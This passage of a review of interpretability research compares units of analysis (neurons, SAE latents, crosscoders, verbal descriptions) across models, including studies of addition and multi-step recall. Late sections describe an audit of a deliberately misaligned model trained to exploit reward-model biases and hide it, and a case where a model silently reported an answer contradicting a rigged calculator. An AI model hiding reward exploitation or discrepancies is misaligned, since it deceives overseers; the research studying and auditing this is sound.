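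These results do not cover the middle layers, where most interpretability research takes place. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to representations at any layer and proves that, under its assumptions, those representations are nearly fixed up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation. This result still wouldn't determine the individual coordinates.

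### Why similar outputs are not enough

Separately trained models never produce exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have almost identical outputs and still have representations that no linear map can match. A simplified version of their construction needs only two dimensions and four words. Each word's output vector has length 10 and points in one of four directions:

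| Word | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | north | north |
| dog | east | south |
| car | south | east |
| bus | west | west |

In both models, when the next word should be "cat", the final activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector for "cat". The same holds for the other words. Both models give the right word a probability of about 99.99%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. But the vector for "cat" is opposite the one for "car" in the first model and opposite the one for "dog" in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn the first model's activations into the second's. Lengthening the output vectors brings the divergence closer to zero without changing the activations.

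The logits do reveal the difference. In a "cat" context, the logit for "dog" is 0 in the first model and −10 in the second. Both values make "dog" so unlikely that KL divergence barely registers the change. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if two models' *logits* are close enough, their last layers must be nearly related by a linear map. KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee:

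(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL

Here τ is the smallest probability that either model ever gives to a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

This matters for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. On an image dataset, a student trained to minimise KL divergence did not preserve concepts that linear probes could read in its teacher, but a student trained to match the logits did. The earlier paper also found dissimilar representations in ordinary image classifiers with similar accuracy. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so size may make representations more similar in practice, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

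### Matching neurons one to one

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Researchers therefore match neurons across models by which inputs activate them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in another over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently had a counterpart active on the same inputs.

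Most of these neurons had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the model's prediction more or less certain. Vision models contain shared neurons too. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of models.

The low percentage is evidence against treating the typical neuron as a natural unit, but one-to-one matching is a strict test. Suppose two models both store the weekday circle in a pair of neurons, and one circle is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other. The models hold the same information, but no neuron in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. Models might therefore share many groups of neurons while sharing few individual ones. The five GPT-2 models also had the same architecture,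 so the percentage is weak evidence of how often neurons recur across different architectures.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

To transfer a direction, researchers run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map between their activations:

h_B ≈ Wh_A + c

If a linear map W converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering vector d in model A becomes Wd in model B, and a probe w trained on model B becomes Wᵀw on model A. Usama and Chang cite work by Huang and colleagues that used such maps to transfer control of behaviour between language models.

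An older technique, model stitching, tests whole layers. Researchers run an input through the first layers of one network, apply a learned map, and let the later layers of another network finish the computation. According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together vision models trained on different image datasets with little loss of performance, and found early layers more interchangeable than late ones. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear projection, and the language model could then caption images.

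Successful transfer shows that a linear map can convert one model's activations into activations the other can use. It is weaker evidence that the two models share a particular direction. When both models have 4,096-dimensional activations, the map W contains about 17 million numbers, so it can fit many accidental relationships. The best test is to transfer a concept that was not used to fit W, with an untrained network as a control.

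A direction can also transfer between models because it tracks a property of the inputs, such as difficulty. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so the probes may have detected difficulty rather than anything about the model's own reasoning. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one, so the models seem to make little use of them.

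### Matched latents and shared dictionaries

SAE latents have no natural order either, so Bangachev and colleagues searched for the one-to-one pairing of two models' latents with the highest overall correlation between activations. Searching over so many pairings will produce some correlation by chance, so they repeated the search after shuffling the inputs. The real correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled average. This shows that the two sets of latents are related, but not much more. With enough data, even a small correlation can be many standard deviations above chance, and an average over all latents doesn't show how many have a close match. Many latents also differ between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, so a latent without a match in another model may still correspond to something that both models represent.

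Training a single dictionary for several models avoids the need for matching. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this for vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one set of latents. The code computed from one model's activation has to reconstruct the activations of every model. This training favors latents that are useful for all the models, so finding shared latents is partly a result of the design.

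A crosscoder also uses one list of latents, but it reads from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each latent i has a direction aᵢ in model A and a direction bᵢ in model B:

ĥ_A = c_A + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

ĥ_B = c_B + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and the penalty

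λ(f₁(|a₁| + |b₁|) + f₂(|a₂| + |b₂|) + …)

If |aᵢ| and |bᵢ| are similar, the latent seems to belong to both models. If |bᵢ| is close to zero, the latent seems to exist only in model A. Researchers have mainly used crosscoders to compare a base model with its post-trained version, hoping that latents found only in the post-trained model would show what post-training added.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many latents that appear exclusive to the chat model are not. One cause is that the sparsity penalty shrinks every contribution and removes the weakest ones, as in an ordinary SAE. A concept that is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model can therefore end up with a base direction of length zero.

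The second problem is that merging two copies of a concept does not lower the penalty. One shared latent of strength f adds λf(|a| + |b|) to the penalty. Two separate latents of the same strength, one for each model, add λf|a| + λf|b|, the same amount. The crosscoder can therefore represent one shared concept as two latents, each exclusive to one model.

Both problems were common in a standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and switching to BatchTopK greatly reduced them. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks weak contributions. It limits how many latents can be active, and two separate latents use twice as much of that limit as one shared latent. Claims about which concepts two models share can therefore depend on the sparsity rule. The chat model also started as a copy of the base model, so the latents they share are poor evidence that separately trained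 models converge.

### Missing evidence for components and descriptions

There seems to be no published comparison of parameter components from separately trained language models. Bushnaq and colleagues compared decompositions of a single model and found that even these had different subcomponents. Comparing two models is harder because a component is a set of changes to particular weights, and the weights of different architectures don't correspond. For models with the same architecture, Huh and colleagues cite evidence that separate training runs often reach similar weights once researchers reorder the neurons. Researchers could try reordering the neurons before comparing components, or they could match components by the tokens on which they are important and by their effects on the output.

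For verbalisers, the closest evidence comes from NLAs that work on fine-tuned copies of their original target model. These copies inherit most of their activations' structure from the original, so this doesn't show that separately trained models hold the same content. A researcher could train a verbaliser for each of two models and compare the descriptions they write for the same text. But the descriptions might agree only because both verbalisers had reconstructed the text or had learned from summaries written by the same third model. A better test would check whether the two descriptions make the same mistakes about facts that the text doesn't reveal, such as a book's date.

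### Other reasons for agreement

Separately trained models are rarely independent of each other. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues which found that overlap in data and tasks makes representations more similar. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones, which they attribute to noise, since there are fewer examples of rare words to learn from. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for human-like reasoning and performance, and that a design's success can depend on how well it suits the available hardware. Both could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

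Models can also appear to share units because the same method was applied to each. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that dictionary methods assume the shared representation is sparse. If that assumption is wrong, it will be wrong in the same way for every model. For example, absorption could lead SAEs trained on two different models to build the "starts with L" direction into their lion latents. The latents would then match because of the sparsity penalty rather than how either model represents spelling. Finding the same unit in several models is more convincing when the models have different training data and architectures, and when methods with different assumptions find it.

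Even when two models do share a unit, that doesn't establish what the unit represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state is active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same state in a second model wouldn't settle the question. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, which researchers can investigate through interventions.

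Searching for shared units also excludes whatever is particular to one model. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct, and found a similarity of 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones. Researchers may therefore learn more from matched units about how models process a question than about how they arrive at an answer. The unmatched units may be the important ones for an auditor. If one company's model has a backdoor or has learned to conceal a secret word, other companies' models are unlikely to contain a counterpart, and an auditor who keeps only the units that recur will discard the evidence.

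## The same behaviour studied with different units

Researchers have studied a few behaviours with more than one unit, so we can check whether the choice of unit changes the conclusion. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the unit, because two studies of the same behaviour often also use different models, prompts and tests.

### Three accounts of addition

Many language models can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined individual neurons and concluded that models do this with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds to results between 4 and 6, and the number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". No single heuristic is enough, but several support the right answer. For 27 + 64, a neuron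 that promotes answers between 85 and 95 and another that promotes answers ending in 1 would both support 91.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same three models (GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) but started from the geometry of their activations. They found that the activation for a number a roughly follows

h(a) = a·c + Σ [cos(2πa/T) p_T + sin(2πa/T) q_T]

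where c, p_T and q_T are fixed vectors and the sum runs over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T contributes a circle, like the weekday circle but with a different period. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with T = 10, which therefore encodes the last digit. The first term grows steadily with a and stretches the circles into a helix.

They tested the formula by running a model on a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with the formula's value for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's raw score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

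A model can add numbers by adding angles on a circle, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm. With a period of T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees. In 27 + 64, the 7 is at 252 degrees and the 4 is at 144. They add up to 396 degrees, which is 36 degrees past a full turn, the position of 1. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

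They could not determine how the MLPs combine the angles. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

In the third account, described by Arora and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features tracked the answer's last digit, while others tracked its tens digit or approximate size. This suggests that the model computes the last digit and the rough size along parallel paths.

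### Do the accounts conflict?

Arora and colleagues looked for the same kinds of feature among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well each neuron's contribution to the output separated answers with a given property, such as ending in 7, from all others. For every last digit, they found a neuron that separated the answers well, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may instead track the approximate sum. The transcoder features found in Claude therefore have close counterparts among the neurons of another model.

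As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder when the answer is divided by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear examples only for 2 and 5. These are two of the periods in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which has no period of 3 or 7.

The neurons' automatic labels mostly didn't describe these roles, so someone who relied on the labels would not have found the arithmetic. For example, the label for the neuron that tracks answers ending in 7 mentions years in texts about US presidents.

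Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the neurons to the geometry in Llama 3.1 8B. They first used distributed alignment search to find a 16-dimensional subspace that controls the answer. They then scored each neuron in layer 18 by how much of its output vector d lies in that subspace:

ω = |Rᵀd| / |d|

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A random vector would score about 0.06, because the subspace has 16 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Just 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4.

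Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case were on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, which would help with large sums.

Each of the 28 neurons has activity that rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. A period-10 neuron looks like a heuristic about the last digit if we record when it is active, but if we look at its output, we see it push the activation towards a position on the period-10 circle. For 18 + 4, the pushes from the period-10 neurons add up to a push towards 2, and the neurons with other periods push towards 22's position on their own circles.

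The short periods make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as 21 or 23 when the correct answer was 22.

Much of the disagreement between "heuristics" and "clock" therefore seems to come from the choice of unit. Labelling neurons one at a time produces a list of patterns, while adding up their outputs reveals positions on circles. The layer probably matters too, since Feucht and colleagues studied the layer where the sum first appears, while many of the last-digit neurons are in later layers, where they can promote particular answers directly.

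Researchers can still disagree about whether these neurons carry out a general method. Feucht and colleagues found that the same neurons also help with questions about months, weekdays and hours, which suggests that the method is general. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Yan and colleagues, who found that models fail systematically when the digits are permuted or replaced with new symbols. But a model could have a general way of adding numbers and still fail to work out which number a new symbol stands for, which weakens this evidence.

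The neurons' periods may also help explain the earlier finding that removing the supposed carry variable barely affected Llama's addition. If the model adds angles, it can get the last digit from the period-10 circle and the rough size from longer periods, so it doesn't need to represent a carry.

Li and Subramani found that few neurons are important in at least half of a task's examples. In Arora and colleagues' data, the best neuron for answers ending in 1 contributed an average of 2.40% on those sums and 0.04% on all others. It matters for about a tenth of the problems, so it would fail Li and Subramani's test even if the model used it the same way every time. They studied other models and five tasks besides addition, so this can explain only part of their result.

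### A circle the model does not use to add

Feucht and colleagues chose months, weekdays and hours because models arrange these concepts in circles. To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B seems to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, although it could move six steps around its circle of months.

They tested this by taking the part of the activation that controls the answer to a months question and inserting it into an ordinary addition problem. With the activation from "six months after August", the model usually output 14 or 114. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. A circle of 12 months would put 3 and 15 at the same position, but the model gave different numbers for them. The model had often calculated the right sum even when it named the wrong month, since inserting the activation from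 these questions produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

The reverse experiment also worked. Inserting the activation from "6+8=" into a months question tended to produce "February". Across the three kinds of question, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

Probes found a circle of weekdays at the token for the day throughout the model, but at the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum appeared. This order suggests that the model does not add by moving around the circle, though a researcher who had only mapped the geometry could easily have concluded that it does. The circle's late appearance at the last token is compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' successful steering along the weekday curve, because they steered the same model at layer 28, after the circle had appeared.

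Feucht and colleagues chose the size of each subspace by its performance on test data, which makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. Steering with the circles from ordinary addition also worked on the other tasks, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal. They studied only one model and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

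Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identified the state or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features, traces which features contribute to the answer, and groups features with similar meanings by hand. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both reasoning and a shortcut.

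The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. In a more specific test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because the diagram correctly predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

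Arora and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of the same kind. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, which matched Lindsey and colleagues' categories. Suppressing the two neurons in the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as suppressing the Dallas features had done in Claude.

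Changing the strength of each group changed the model's top answer in the expected way, except for the group representing the word "state". By changing the strength of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

Both studies conclude that the models identify Texas as a step towards answering "Austin", and this agreement is more convincing because they used different units. The close match between their groups is less convincing, because Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to expect and kept only 9% of the neurons they had traced. Lindsey and colleagues also selected their examples, and say that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

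The two studies don't show which unit gives the simpler explanation, because they used different models, prompts and rules for selecting parts. Researchers could settle this by tracing the same prompts in one model with both neurons and transcoder features, then testing which explanation better predicts the results of new interventions.

### Comparing written descriptions with features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit that comes from Lindsey and colleagues. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, transcoder features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Steering these features changed the rhyme only when applied at that token. The NLA detected "rabbit" at the same token in Opus 4.6, so both units give evidence of a plan at the line break.

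The interventions worked less well in Opus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description about a mouse. This had no effect in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The failure in Opus may be due more to the layer or the model than to the use of written descriptions as a unit.

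In another case, the two methods contributed different information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

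They then traced the answer with sparse features. An "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the original problem, and this early answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did. The features confirmed the early calculation and showed how the model used it, which the descriptions could not do. The features provide less support for the claim that the model noticed the mismatch.

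### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs and SAEs in an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

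The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models, but not if the report only listed the habits.

The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on activations from the same layer, using ordinary text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the main win rates: 12% to 15% with an NLA when the auditor could not search the training data, and less than 3% without one. The benefit of each tool depended on what the auditor could search:

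| Training data available to search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raised the win rate to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| Text from the first stage of training, including the invented documents | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | Some improvement | No reliable improvement |

The NLA didn't help in the second case because the auditor quickly found the invented documents by searching for terms such as "reward model". With all the data available, the auditor mostly searched the later training data, where it expected to find the cause, and did worse.

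In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of this behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

This difference comes from how the tools were trained as well as from the unit. The NLA's verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded information about the invented study. The SAE started without that information and learned its features from ordinary text, where the idea may rarely have been active. In earlier work by Bricken and others, auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. An SAE can therefore represent the common cause if its training data contains enough examples.

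The verbaliser might also have recalled the study instead of reading the answer from the activation. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. This counts somewhat against recall, because the layer shouldn't have mattered so much if the verbaliser were only repeating what it had learned. A better test would start an NLA from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and see whether it still names the common cause.

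The rule for winning also suited the NLA, because a sentence can easily state that several habits exploit a known bias, whereas a feature for chocolate in recipes cannot. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the auditor found, so it would have had little advantage if the score had counted those. Even with the NLA, the auditor failed in at least 85% of attempts when it could not search the training data.

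### What benchmarks reward

Benchmarks compare units on the same model and data, which removes some of these problems, but their scoring rules can also favour particular units. Arora and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which supervised methods often outperformed sparse dictionaries. One, by Wu and colleagues, introduced AxBench, which tests how well methods detect and steer concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. The difference of means did best at detection, and prompting did best at steering, while SAEs were not competitive at either.

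For detection, the supervised methods are given labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE must already have a suitable latent. If a concept has 100 examples and an SAE splits it into two latents, one active on 60 of them and the other on the remaining 40, the best single latent misses 40 examples. A direction fitted to the labels can detect all 100. This test is fair for someone who already knows the concept, but it doesn't measure an SAE's ability to find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

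The steering test score depends on the text the model produces. Prompting can score well without identifying any part of the network, so a high score doesn't show that a method has found a unit the model uses. The results also predate Shafran and colleagues' groups of neurons, which steered better than the difference of means in a different test.

In the other study, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on SAE latents and compared them with probes trained directly on activations. The latents gave no consistent advantage. An SAE calculates its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they may leave some out. They could still help if sparsity made a concept easier to learn from a few examples, but the study found no reliable benefit of this kind.

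The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), also from 2025, includes a test of methods for finding circuits. The test measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. For Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average score of 0.74 for random circuits, 0.41 to 0.45 for methods that select whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.08 to 0.16 for most methods that select the connections between them.

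The benchmark measures a circuit's size by its share of the model's connections, which helps explain the gap. If a task needs one of a head's 100 connections, a method that selects connections can include only that one, but a method that selects heads must include all 100. The test does not compare neurons with SAE features, because its smallest parts are heads and MLP blocks.

The causal-variable test bears more directly on which unit a model uses. It scores swaps like those in distributed alignment search, which did best on the test. SAE features did no better than ordinary coordinates of the activation.

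The search has an advantage because it learns its subspace by making such swaps succeed, which is what the benchmark measures, whereas an SAE's features are fixed before anyone proposes a variable. A learned map can also make swaps succeed for a variable that the model has no reason to contain, as with the false gender rule in Pythia. A benchmark could guard against this by including false variables and penalising methods that appear to find them.
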